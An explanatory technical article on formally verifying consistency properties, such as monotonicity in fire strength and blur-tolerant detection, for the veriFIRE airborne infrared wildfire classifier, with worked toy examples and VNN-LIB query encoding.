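# Formal verification of consistency properties in neural perception systems

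## The wildfire detector and what a verifier is asked

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof to establish that the network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Networks that interpret sensor data are a natural target for verification because engineers often know how the output should change when the scene changes, even when they cannot specify the correct output. For example, if a fire in an infrared image grows stronger, a fire detector's confidence should not fall. Such requirements are called consistency properties. To check one, an engineer translates it into a query for a verifier, a program that tries either to prove the requirement or to find an input that violates it.

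One industrial attempt to do this is veriFIRE, a project that Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence electronics company, runs with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It concerns an airborne wildfire detector and received a grant from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), a short report on work in progress, says the project aims to make the detector more reliable and to bring verification tools from university research into use on a real system.

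### The detector and its training data

Infrared sensors on an aircraft record a stream of images. A neural network, the candidate network, processes the stream and crops out small regions that look suspicious. Each crop then goes to another network, the classifier, in the form of two aligned frames of 25 by 25 pixels. One frame holds the background as the sensors recorded it earlier and the other holds the current view. Because the frames are aligned, a given pixel covers the same patch of ground in both, and a difference between them points to something new, such as a fire that has just started. The classifier turns these 1,250 numbers into a single number, the score, and the system issues an alert if the score reaches a threshold τ. (The project's papers also call the classifier the detector, or N, and the 2022 report writes the threshold as δ.)

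The system can raise a false alarm or miss a fire. A false alarm, such as one caused by a sun-heated roof, wastes responders' time, and if it happens often enough, people stop responding. A missed fire has time to spread. Lowering the threshold τ catches more faint fires but also flags more hot roofs, and raising it does the reverse. No choice of τ can catch a fire in a region that the candidate network does not crop, because the classifier never receives that region. A proof about the classifier alone therefore does not cover that fire.

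To learn the difference between a fire and a hot roof, the classifier needs many examples of small fires, and labelled infrared images of small targets are not plentiful. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of the wider field, lists collections of real images with 427, 515, 590 and 1,000 pictures in them, and finds the one with 427 too small to cover large changes of scene. The wildfire project makes its training samples by planting. The developers take a recorded background, leave the earlier frame as it is, and add the heat pattern of a simulated fire to the current frame. If *b* is the current frame without a fire, *t* the pattern of a fire of unit strength and *s* the strength, the planted frame is

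$$b + s \cdot t.$$

Amir and colleagues treat planting as linear in this way for fires smaller than a single pixel. Such a fire has no visible outline and hides almost none of the ground around it, so its radiation adds to what the sensor would have recorded without it, and a fire twice as strong adds twice as much. The sensor may smear the signal over a few neighbouring pixels, but the smear keeps its shape as the fire strengthens. A large fire would have a shape of its own and block out part of the background, so addition would describe it badly.

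Planting is common in infrared detection. *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2021) describes a more elaborate version for targets such as ships and aircraft. The procedure first identifies the type of background, to avoid errors such as placing a ship in the sky. It then adjusts the target's brightness until it stands out from its surroundings by a set ratio between 3 and 6, and smooths the result with a 5 by 5 blur. Finally, a person discards the images that look wrong.

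Planting is useful for verification because the number *s* controls the fire's strength. When a sensor records a real fire, nobody knows exactly what the same image would have looked like had the fire been twice as strong. With a planted fire, doubling *s* produces that image, so "the same fire, but stronger" has an exact meaning that a solver can work with. However, any proof that relies on planting is about planted fires, and it applies to real ones only to the extent that *t* resembles them.

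### What the classifier computes

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a trained network as a graph in which each node takes numbers from earlier nodes, performs one operation and passes the result on. Most of the operations are weighted sums, in which the node multiplies each incoming number by a constant, adds up the products and adds one more constant. Training sets these constants, which do not change afterwards.

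A chain of weighted sums can compute only what a single weighted sum can, so networks put a simple nonlinear step between them. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

Image networks apply their weighted sums by convolution. A small set of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image and produces one output at each position, so the network reacts to a local pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. The version of the classifier that the project has run its queries on starts with 64 kernels. Each covers 3 by 3 pixels in both frames, so every output is a weighted sum of 18 pixel values plus a constant. A max-pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which shrinks each map of outputs from 23 by 23 to 11 by 11. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling reduce each map to a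 single number, and two ordinary layers of weighted sums turn the resulting 64 numbers into the score.

The network has 92,481 parameters, which are the constants in the sums and in some rescaling steps between them. This is small for an image network. The benchmark networks at this year's competition for verifiers ranged from as few as 100 parameters to 138 million.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

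*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a network, a property and a time limit. The property consists of a precondition, which defines a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. For the wildfire classifier, the precondition might be "this background, with a planted fire of any strength between 1 and 2", and the postcondition "the score is at least τ".

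Verifiers do not attack this statement head-on. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, they work on its mirror image. Write *f* for the network, *X* for the region of inputs and ψ for the postcondition. The engineer wants to know whether

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)),$$

that is, whether the postcondition holds for every input in the region. The verifier searches instead for a counterexample:

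$$\exists x \in X:\ \neg\,\psi(f(x)).$$

The query therefore describes a violation. In the example, it would combine "the strength is between 1 and 2" with "the score is below τ", and the verifier would search for an input that satisfies both conditions.

In practice, the verifier takes two files. One holds the network, in a standard exchange format called ONNX, and the other holds the query, usually in a language called VNN-LIB. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of a query, in which a series of lines sets a lower and an upper limit on each input variable and a last line compares two outputs. They write that the network is kept in its own file so that the verifier can work on the same file that will run in the deployed system, rather than on a transcription of it.

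A query can end in one of three ways. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that the verifier found an input that meets every condition in the query, which proves the property false. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds throughout the region. A timeout means that the verifier reached its time limit before finding an answer.

Newcomers often read the first two results backwards because "satisfied" sounds like good news, but it means that a description of failure has been satisfied. After a timeout, the property may still be false even if the solver searched for hours and found nothing, so a timeout should not be treated as a weak pass.

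A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the reported input through the network and look at the output. An UNSAT answer normally comes with no evidence that is as easy to check. The competition's scoring rules therefore require that, when two tools contradict each other, the tool that reported a violation must supply an input that causes it. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

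### A proof over a region and a test on samples

An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, makes the difference between proof and testing concrete. Its only input is the strength *s* of a planted fire, and its score is

$$y = 3 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.5).$$

Let τ be 2, and suppose that every fire with a strength from 1 to 4 should set off an alert. A tester who tries the strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets the scores 3, 3, 3 and 7, which all pass. But fires with strengths between 2.25 and 2.75 go unreported because their scores are below 2. At 2.5, for example, the score is 1. Given the query "*s* is between 1 and 4 and *y* is below 2", a verifier would return SAT and a value of *s* from that range.

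Shrinking the region to strengths from 3 to 4 changes the answer to UNSAT. Both ReLUs then have positive inputs, so the formula simplifies to 4*s* − 9, which is at least 3 throughout the region. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, but not a strength of 2.5, which lies outside the region.

A careful tester could try more points if the input were one-dimensional, but the classifier takes 1,250 input numbers. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be more than $10^{376}$ different inputs, far more than any test set could cover. Amir and colleagues therefore regard statistical testing as inadequate on its own for a system where a missed fire can do so much harm. Tests can still estimate how often the detector is right on the scenes it will encounter, which proofs over small regions cannot do.

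### Robustness, and what the clients wanted instead

Someone then has to decide what to prove. Nobody can state mathematically what it means for the classifier to recognise fires correctly. Albarghouthi similarly points out that a picture of a cat has no mathematical definition, which is why people train a network to recognise one. But it is often possible to define a narrower property that a good network should have.

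Most verification work has settled on local robustness. Take an image *x* that the network classifies correctly, and require that no small change to it alters the answer. In the form that Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give, the requirement is

$$\forall x':\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x),$$

where ε limits the size of the change. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every pixel may move by up to 0.1, independently of the others, and the network must still read the same digit.

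Robustness is popular partly because small changes that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify an image. It is also convenient, because its definition requires no knowledge of what the image shows and so works equally well for digits, traffic signs and malware. Alberti and colleagues, who favour richer properties, argue that this convenience keeps the field centred on robustness. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list support this claim to a fair degree. Many concern perturbed pixels, in one case anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 in the image. Exceptions include networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, where some properties require the output to move in the right direction when the input changes.

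For the wildfire detector, Amir and colleagues report that local robustness was "of limited interest" to the system's potential clients, which simple geometry helps explain. Suppose the system detects a planted fire of strength 1, so that the current frame is *b* + *t*. If the fire doubles, the frame becomes *b* + 2*t*. If it goes out, the frame becomes *b*. Both changes have the same size, that of *t*, but opposite directions. Any ε large enough to include the doubled fire therefore also includes the empty background, where the right answer is no alert. A classifier that was robust at that ε would classify the fire and the empty background the same way. At a smaller ε, the doubled fire falls outside the region, so the proof does not cover it.

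Robustness treats all directions of change alike, but the clients cared about only one. They wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a fire, it will also detect a stronger one. This guarantee concerns a tiny part of the inputs the classifier could receive. For a given background *b* and fire pattern *t*, these inputs lie on a single line, *b* + *s*·*t*, where the strength *s* increases from the level the system has already detected.

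## Stating the consistency property

The clients want a fire that sets off an alert to do so when it is stronger, too. An engineer can turn this wish into several mathematical requirements, some much stronger than others. All of them use the planted input, written here with both frames: $b_1$ is the earlier frame and $b_2$ the current one before planting. For a fire with pattern $t$ and strength α, the classifier receives

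$$x(\alpha) = (b_1,\ b_2 + \alpha t).$$

The fire at α = 1 is the baseline fire. The score is $f(x(\alpha))$, where $f$ is the classifier.

### Three versions of the requirement

The strictest version is pairwise monotonicity. It compares any two strengths between 1 and a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$ and requires the stronger fire to score at least as high:

$$\forall \alpha, \alpha' \in [1, \alpha_{\max}]:\ \alpha' \ge \alpha \ \Rightarrow\ f(x(\alpha')) \ge f(x(\alpha)).$$

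Amir and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2022 under the name local consistency, without an upper limit on the strength. The project's 2026 paper, also titled *veriFIRE* and written by Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, adds the limit. For their queries, however, Refaeli and colleagues use a weaker version, anchored monotonicity, which compares each strength only with the baseline:

$$\forall \alpha \in [1, \alpha_{\max}]:\ f(x(\alpha)) \ge f(x(1)).$$

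Persistent detection compares the score with the alert threshold instead of with another score:

$$\forall \alpha \in [1, \alpha_{\max}]:\ f(x(\alpha)) \ge \tau.$$

Pairwise monotonicity implies anchored monotonicity, because the anchored condition is the pairwise one with the weaker fire held at strength 1. Anchored monotonicity implies persistent detection only if the baseline fire sets off an alert. In that case, $f(x(\alpha)) \ge f(x(1)) \ge \tau$ for every strength α in the range. If the baseline score is below τ, persistent detection fails at α = 1.

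None of these implications works in reverse, as a toy classifier with two pixels and no earlier frame shows. The background is $b = (0.5, 1)$, the fire pattern is $t = (1, 2)$, and the strength $s$ runs from 1 to 2. The input is $b + s \cdot t$, and the score is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 4) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3).$$

The positive term grows with the fire's strength $s$ throughout the range. The negative term stays at zero until $s$ reaches 1.5 and then grows twice as fast as the positive one. The score therefore rises from 0.5 at $s = 1$ to 1.0 at $s = 1.5$ and falls back to 0.5 at $s = 2$. Anchored monotonicity holds because the score never drops below its baseline, but pairwise monotonicity fails because a fire of strength 2 scores lower than one of strength 1.5.

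Suppose training had given the negative term a weight of 1.2. The score at $s = 2$ would then be 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, which is below the baseline, so anchored monotonicity would fail as well. This violation causes a missed fire only if τ exceeds 0.3. For example, with τ = 0.4, the system reports the baseline fire but misses the one twice as strong.

| Requirement for $s$ from 1 to 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.2 |
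|---|---|---|
| Pairwise monotonicity | fails | fails |
| Anchored monotonicity | holds | fails |
| Persistent detection, τ = 0.3 | holds | holds |
| Persistent detection, τ = 0.4 | holds | fails |
| Persistent detection, τ = 0.6 | fails | fails |

A system can satisfy anchored monotonicity and still behave in the way the clients wanted to exclude. With weight 1 and τ set to 0.8, the toy system reports fires with strengths from 1.3 to 1.7 but misses the stronger ones. A proof of anchored monotonicity would not reveal this, because the missed fires all still score at least as high as the baseline fire, which the system also misses.

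Pairwise monotonicity rules out such a gap for every possible threshold. If the score never falls as the fire grows, it cannot reach τ and then drop below it again. Conversely, if a stronger fire scores lower than a weaker one, a threshold set at the weaker fire's score detects the weaker fire and misses the stronger one. Pairwise monotonicity is therefore the right requirement for clients who have not settled on a threshold or may change it later. A proof of persistent detection, by contrast, remains valid if they lower τ but not if they raise it.

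Amir and colleagues also conclude that, under pairwise monotonicity, the system is reliable above some fire strength. This requires the further assumption that the score reaches τ, because a classifier that gives every image a score of zero satisfies both kinds of monotonicity and never reports a fire. The three requirements together still allow a classifier that gives every image a score of one and so reports a fire everywhere.

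### Why the requirement follows the fire and not the pixels

Monotonicity usually concerns a single input that has its own meaning. Albarghouthi gives the example of a house-price model, where a larger floor area should not lower the predicted price. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, mentions credit scoring and insurance, where regulators require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

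A good fire detector should violate a pixel-by-pixel version of this property, which would require that the score not fall when any pixel of the current frame gets brighter. Suppose the sun comes out between the two frames and brightens every pixel by at least as much as a fire would have. The sunlit scene would then have to score at least as high as the fire, so a system able to detect the fire would also raise a false alarm. To tell the two scenes apart, the classifier has to compare each pixel with its neighbours, and brighter neighbours should then count against a fire. The score should also often fall as pixels of the earlier frame brighten, since heat that was already there is not a new fire.

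The negative term in the toy classifier plays this kind of role. As Albarghouthi notes, a ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so a network built from ReLUs can lower its score for a stronger signal only if some of its weights are negative. Those weights are useful, so a requirement that excluded them would exclude good detectors. The wildfire requirement excludes only the case where they outweigh the positive weights along the single direction $t$.

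Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, argued early on that properties of image classifiers should be based on physical changes. They made two altered copies of a handwritten digit, one brighter and one with random noise. Measured as usual by the largest change in any pixel, the brighter copy was 17.16 from the original and the noisy copy was 16.02. A region around the original defined by that distance cannot include the brighter digit without also including the noisy one, although only the brighter digit should clearly keep its label. They therefore define the region by the parameters of a transformation. For changes of lighting, each pixel value $p$ becomes $\mu p + \nu$, where $\mu$ controls contrast and $\nu$ brightness, and the classifier must give the same label for all values of $\mu$ and $\nu$ in a chosen range.

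Like a change of contrast, planting replaces a region of pixels with a physical parameter. But α multiplies only the fire, whereas multiplying the whole image by μ also strengthens the hot roof. The condition on the output differs too, because only a fall in the score counts as a violation.

Networks whose inputs are physical quantities need no such construction. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance network with five inputs such as distance and relative speed. Its engineers could state a requirement for an intruder directly ahead by setting limits on those inputs. People want to state requirements about objects in the world, but a network receives only a vector of numbers, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. The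 wildfire classifier has this gap because it has no input for fire strength, and the planting formula bridges it.

### One background or every background

Each requirement so far is local, meaning that it concerns one background and one fire pattern, and a proof of it does not apply to other scenes. In the toy example with weight 1, pairwise monotonicity fails for $b = (0.5, 1)$ and $t = (1, 2)$. If the second background pixel is 0 instead of 1, the negative term stays at zero up to $s = 2$, and pairwise monotonicity holds. It also holds on the original background if the fire pattern is $(1, 1)$.

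Amir and colleagues define the global version as local consistency for every fire pattern in a set $\mathcal{S}$ and every background in a set $\mathcal{B}$. They note that these sets need not be finite and that the global property is much harder to prove. Proving it first requires a definition of $\mathcal{B}$, which should include every background the aircraft might meet and exclude images that no sensor would produce. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases no precise mathematical definition exists for the inputs a network will encounter. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known examples.

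An engineer could instead let $\mathcal{B}$ contain every image whose pixel values lie within the sensor's range. That set is exactly defined, but nearly all of its images are meaningless noise. A violation on one of these noise images would refute the global property without exposing any fault that matters in flight. A list of recorded backgrounds avoids this problem, but it yields one local property per recording, and even if all of them hold, they do not prove anything about the next flight.

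*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses "global" more broadly, for requirements that cover a network's entire input domain. Boetius and Leue argue for this scope because a deployed network is very likely to meet inputs unlike any known example, which local proofs do not cover. This is a fair objection for the wildfire classifier, since any list of recordings omits some real scenes, but covering the whole domain brings back the noise images, which are not real scenes.

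### Comparing two runs of a network

To refute persistent detection, a solver needs to find one image with a score below τ. A single image can never refute pairwise monotonicity. In the toy, the score of 0.5 at $s = 2$ is a violation only because the score at $s = 1.5$ is 1.0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction, between safety properties, which concern the output of one run, and relational specifications, which concern the relationship between several. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* and other work in the field class relational specifications as hyperproperties. If a property relates two runs, the literature also calls it a 2-safety property, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes a counterexample to it as a pair of runs. (Cordeiro and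 colleagues use "hyperproperty" differently, for requirements that must hold on any input and not just near the data.)

The standard way to check such a property is self-composition, which places copies of the same network side by side and treats them as one larger network. Boetius and Leue build a general method on this. Their method needs two small auxiliary networks, which an engineer constructs by hand and does not train. One of them, $\mathrm{net}_{In}$, takes a point $w$ from a box of numbers and produces the inputs to compare. The other, $\mathrm{net}_{Sat}$, takes those inputs and the resulting outputs and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when the requirement holds. For two runs, the combined network is

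$$g(w) = \mathrm{net}_{Sat}\big(x, x', f(x), f(x')\big), \quad (x, x') = \mathrm{net}_{In}(w).$$

The hyperproperty holds if and only if $g(w) \ge 0$ for every $w$ in the box. That is an ordinary property of a single network, so an existing verifier can check it if it accepts networks with branches.

Pairwise monotonicity for one planted fire fits this scheme. The box contains all pairs of strengths $(s_1, s_2)$ between 1 and $\alpha_{\max}$. The input network sorts each pair and plants a fire of each strength, and the other network subtracts the weaker fire's score from the stronger fire's. ReLUs can sort the pair because $\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$. For the toy, the pair (2, 1.5) gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, a negative difference, so the pair violates monotonicity.

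The set of inputs to compare must be defined carefully, as Boetius and Leue's example of global monotonicity shows. They want an output not to increase when input number $i$ increases. As printed, their definition orders the two inputs by number $i$ and leaves all the other numbers free. This is far too strong, because two inputs that agree in number $i$ and differ elsewhere satisfy the ordering condition in both directions, so their outputs would have to be equal. In the house-price example, with the direction reversed so that the price must not fall as size increases, a large house in a cheap district would have to cost at least as much as a smaller one in the most expensive district. Wurm's definition avoids the problem by requiring the two inputs to be identical except in number $i$. Planting also avoids it, because both inputs contain the same background.

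This framework also allows the input to change along a fire pattern instead of a single coordinate. Wurm refers to earlier work on rules extracted from networks, in which the output must not fall from $x$ to $y$ whenever $Ax \le Ay$ for a chosen matrix $A$. For the toy's pattern (1, 2), $A$ can have the rows (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 2). The first two restrict $y - x$ to multiples of (1, 2), and the third rules out negative multiples.

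Anchored monotonicity relates two runs, but for a fixed background and pattern, one of them is always the baseline. An engineer can run the classifier once on the baseline and record the score as a constant, so that a single image is then enough to show a violation. Boetius and Leue similarly explain that local robustness needs only one run because it has a fixed reference point. The shortcut doesn't work if the background may vary, because the baseline score then varies with it. The shortcut partly explains why a project limited to standard tools would choose the anchored version, even though the pairwise version is closer to what the clients want.

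The need for two copies of the network does not by itself put the problem in a harder complexity class. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as is checking a simple limit on the output over a region. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm, but no known method quickly proves the absence of violations for all networks. In practice, a network twice the size can still take much longer to check. Wurm's result is worse for networks with sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that map any number into the range from 0 to 1. For these networks, the problem is at least as hard as a class of problems involving polynomial equations over the real numbers. The classifier that Amir and colleagues described in 2022 has a sigmoid only at its output. Because a sigmoid preserves order, an engineer can leave it out and check monotonicity on the number that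 enters it.

### Detection under blur

Refaeli and colleagues also consider a requirement unrelated to a fire getting stronger. The appearance of a sub-pixel fire depends mainly on how the sensor's optics spread its heat. The amount of spread differs between sensors, even of the same model, because of small manufacturing variations. The fire's position within the pixel also matters, because a fire at the centre puts most of its energy in that pixel, while one at a corner spreads it across four and produces a lower peak.

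The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function $\psi(u, v, \sigma)$ that describes this spread. Here $u$ and $v$ give the fire's position relative to the centre of the pixel, each from −0.5 to 0.5, and σ is the width of the blur. The function returns 25 numbers, the share of energy in each pixel of a 5 by 5 patch. According to Refaeli and colleagues, hardly any energy falls outside the patch, and laboratory measurements confirmed that the function's error is negligible next to the sensor's noise. For a fire of intensity $I$, blur-tolerant detection requires

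$$f\big(b_1,\ b_2 + I \cdot \psi(u, v, \sigma)\big) \ge \tau$$

for every position in the pixel, every σ in the manufacturing range Σ and every $I$ between $I_0$ and $I_1$, where the patch lies at the centre of the crop and adds nothing to the pixels outside it.

This is persistent detection with four varying parameters instead of one. Comparing scores would make less sense here, because nobody expects the score to rise or fall in any particular way as a fire moves from the left side of a pixel to the right. But the system should report the fire in both places.

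To set the threshold τ, the developers ran the classifier on extensive flight recordings without fires and used the distribution of scores to choose a value that met the required average rate of false alarms. They then tested the classifier on planted fires under randomly sampled conditions and chose a minimum intensity $I_0$ at which its performance was satisfactory. The upper limit $I_1$ follows from constraints of the sensor and its manufacture. The values of $I_0$, $I_1$ and Σ are confidential.

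Since $I_0$ comes from random tests, the query checks whether a result that held for samples holds everywhere in the range. A violation near $I_0$ may simply mean that the developers set the minimum too low. For example, a fire that the classifier usually detects at that intensity might go unreported when it sits at the corner of a pixel, on a sensor with unusually wide blur. Raising $I_0$ would remove the violation, but the guarantee would then cover only stronger fires. Retraining the classifier changes its scores, so the developers have to set τ again, and therefore $I_0$ too. The new classifier then faces a different requirement from the old one, so comparing their results directly is misleading.

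### Consistency over time and between outputs

Albarghouthi uses "consistency" for some other requirements that come from common knowledge about the world. A network that tracks football players on video should not place a player on the right side of the pitch in one frame and on the left in the next. A network that describes how objects are stacked should not report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A.

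The stacking requirement involves only the outputs of a single run, so an engineer can state it without describing any image. The wildfire classifier has only one output, so it can't be checked this way. The football requirement relates two runs. It is difficult to define which pairs of images could be consecutive frames, because players move, the camera may turn, and the light may change.

The wildfire requirement differs from what happens in flight for the same reason. Pairwise monotonicity compares two versions of the same moment that differ only in the strength of the fire. By the time a real fire has doubled, the aircraft has moved, the fire has shifted within its pixel and the background is different. A proof for each of the two backgrounds would show that a stronger fire scores at least as high as a weaker one on the same background, but the weak fire could still score 0.9 on the first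 background and the strong fire 0.7 on the second. To rule this out, the specifier would need persistent detection on both backgrounds or a further requirement that links them.

### Choices that can go wrong

Albarghouthi and others in the field think specification is harder than verification. The wildfire requirement is short, but whoever writes it must make several decisions that the formula does not settle.

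The 2022 definition covers arbitrarily strong fires, although linear planting suits only early, sub-pixel ones. A violation at a strength of 50 might therefore concern an image that could never occur. The formal definition in the 2026 paper likewise covers every α ≥ 1, but the queries stop at $\alpha_{\max} = 2$. This limit is more physically sensible, but a proof up to 2 does not establish the property as defined. In the toy example with weight 1, anchored monotonicity holds up to $s = 2$ and fails immediately beyond it, with a score of 0.4 at $s = 2.1$.

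The baseline needs equal care, because lowering it can make anchored monotonicity easier to satisfy. With weight 1.2, the toy classifier fails when the baseline is $s = 1$. If the specifier lowers the baseline to 0.75, the same classifier passes over a wider range, because the score at the baseline is now 0.25 and no fire between 0.75 and 2 scores less. This cannot happen with pairwise monotonicity, where a wider range always makes the requirement stricter.

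The specifier also decides which frames contain the fire. The 2022 definition plants a signal in the whole image stream, whereas the 2026 version plants it only in the current frame, as if the fire had just appeared. A slowly growing fire would also show up faintly in the earlier frame. Refaeli and colleagues write that a separate preprocessing algorithm handles this case before the images reach the classifier. The requirement does not cover that algorithm, so for slow fires the value of a proof depends on how well the algorithm works.

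Finally, there is the question of how large a fall in the score matters. As stated, both kinds of monotonicity count a drop of one millionth as a violation. Wurm raises a similar objection to a security property under which a network's output must not depend at all on secret inputs: trained networks will typically fail it by margins far too small to matter. A specifier can allow for this by choosing a tolerance δ and requiring

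$$f(x(\alpha)) \ge f(x(1)) - \delta.$$

The toy model with weight 1.2 passes this test if δ is 0.2. Allowing this tolerance weakens the detection guarantee, because the baseline score must now be at least τ + δ to ensure that every stronger fire in the range triggers an alert. Requiring the score to strictly increase would be too demanding. Albarghouthi mentions this as an option for some problems, but a ReLU network's output can be flat in places, and a fire that already scores well above the threshold does not need to score higher.

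## Turning the property into a solver query

According to the 2026 *veriFIRE* paper, current verifiers typically accept linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and networks made of common operations such as weighted sums, convolutions, ReLUs and pooling. No verifier accepts a formula about fires, so the engineer has to express the requirement in these terms. For a planted fire, one extra layer and a short text file are enough.

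### The procedure for anchored monotonicity

1. Choose the physical parameter and its range. Here it is the strength $s$, from 1 to $\alpha_{\max}$.
2. Put a fixed linear layer in front of the classifier. It takes the single number $s$ and outputs the planted image $L(s) = b + s \cdot t$. Its weights are the fire pattern, with zeros for the earlier frame, and its constants are the two background frames. The layer and the classifier together form a composed network.
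3. Run the composed network once at $s = 1$ and record the baseline score $y_{\mathrm{base}}$.
4. Negate the property, so that the query asks for an $s$ in the range that scores below $y_{\mathrm{base}}$.
5. Save the composed network as an ONNX file and the negated property as a VNN-LIB file.
6. Test the encoding on samples before starting the solver.

Refaeli and colleagues build one composed network for each pair of a background and a fire pattern. The network file therefore contains the scene, and the query file needs only the range of strengths and the baseline score.

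In the toy classifier, the background is (0.5, 1) and the pattern is (1, 2), so the new layer computes $x_1 = 0.5 + s$ and $x_2 = 1 + 2s$. The score at $s = 1$ is 0.5. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the current version of the language, the query for strengths from 1 to 2 looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input S real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
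(assert (>= S[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= S[0] 2.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.5))
```

The first three lines name the network and declare its input and output as single numbers. The last line describes the violation. With weight 1 on the negative term, the solver returns UNSAT because no strength in the range gives a score below 0.5. With weight 1.2, it returns SAT, and the counterexample can be any strength above about 1.86.

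The inequality in the last line has to be strict. If it were "at most 0.5", the baseline fire itself would satisfy it, and the answer would be SAT for every classifier. Rounding can cause the same error. If the baseline score is 0.4999996 and the engineer writes 0.5 in the file, $s = 1$ counts as a violation. Rounding the baseline down is safer. Some tools do not accept strict inequalities. Ladner and colleagues mention that Agate did not support them when its developer entered it in this year's competition. For such a tool, the engineer can write "at most $y_{\mathrm{base}} - \delta$" with a small positive δ, but this leaves drops smaller than δ unchecked.

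The extra layer adds very little work for the solver. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so in the toy example the new layer merges with the next one, and the two ReLUs receive $s - 0.5$ and $2s - 3$. In the wildfire classifier, the first convolution produces 33,856 numbers (64 maps of 23 by 23), and each becomes a constant plus a multiple of $s$. If the fire pattern covers only the central 5 by 5 pixels, a 3 by 3 kernel overlaps it at 49 positions, so at most 3,136 of these numbers depend on $s$.

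A mistake in the layer produces a valid query about the wrong images, and the solver's answer will not reveal it. The engineer should therefore plant fires of several strengths with the ordinary simulator, score them with the original classifier, and check that the composed network gives the same scores up to rounding. This exposes swapped frames, misordered pixels, and any rescaling of pixel values that the training code applies after planting but the new layer omits. Running a query with a known answer also helps. For example, raising the baseline by 0.1 must produce SAT, because the baseline fire then violates the property.

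Counterexamples need a similar check. Ladner and colleagues report that some tools in the competition gave counterexamples without output values, or with values that differed from the network's real output. The organisers therefore use only the reported inputs and recompute the outputs with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. For the wildfire detector, it also makes sense to plant a fire of the reported strength in the image and score the result with the original classifier.

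### Removing a final sigmoid

A sigmoid at the classifier's output is an unnecessary complication for the solver, and some tools do not support it. Bright, another entrant in the competition, handles only ReLU activations. Removing the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, but every fixed number in the query has to move to the new scale. If $z$ is the number that enters the sigmoid, a score of at least τ is equivalent to

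$$z \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

Without the sigmoid, a threshold of 0.9 becomes about 2.20, and a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0. An engineer who removes the sigmoid but leaves 0.9 in the query is checking a threshold of about 0.71 on the original scale. The baseline score needs no conversion if it is computed by running the network without its sigmoid.

Tolerances are harder to convert. A drop in the score from 0.50 to 0.45 is a drop of 0.20 on the new scale, but a drop from 0.97 to 0.92 is a drop of 1.03. For anchored monotonicity, the engineer can convert the single number $y_{\mathrm{base}} - \delta$. Pairwise monotonicity has no such number, so the engineer has to choose a new tolerance on the new scale.

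### Why the parameter has to stay in the query

It might seem simpler to skip the extra layer and give the verifier a range for each pixel. In the toy, as $s$ runs from 1 to 2, $x_1$ runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and $x_2$ from 3 to 5. A query over this box of pixel values needs no change to the network. But it returns SAT even with weight 1, for which anchored monotonicity holds. One counterexample is (1.5, 5), with the score

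$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = -0.5.$$

No fire produces this input, because the first pixel would require a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 2. Every planted image satisfies $x_2 = 2x_1$, but the box does not enforce that relation.

The box contains every planted image, so an UNSAT result over the box proves the property for all of them. A SAT result is inconclusive until someone checks whether the counterexample is a planted image. This becomes less likely as the pattern covers more pixels. A pattern that covers 25 pixels gives a box with $2^{25}$ corners, about 34 million, and only two of them are planted images.

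Splitting the range of strengths into short pieces, each with its own box, makes the boxes fit better, but this isn't always enough to prove the property. In the toy example, the last piece runs from $2 - w$ to 2, and the lowest score in its box is $0.5 - w$. That is below the baseline for any width $w > 0$, so the proof fails with any number of pieces, even though the property is true. With a tolerance of 0.01, pieces of width 0.01 near the top of the range would work.

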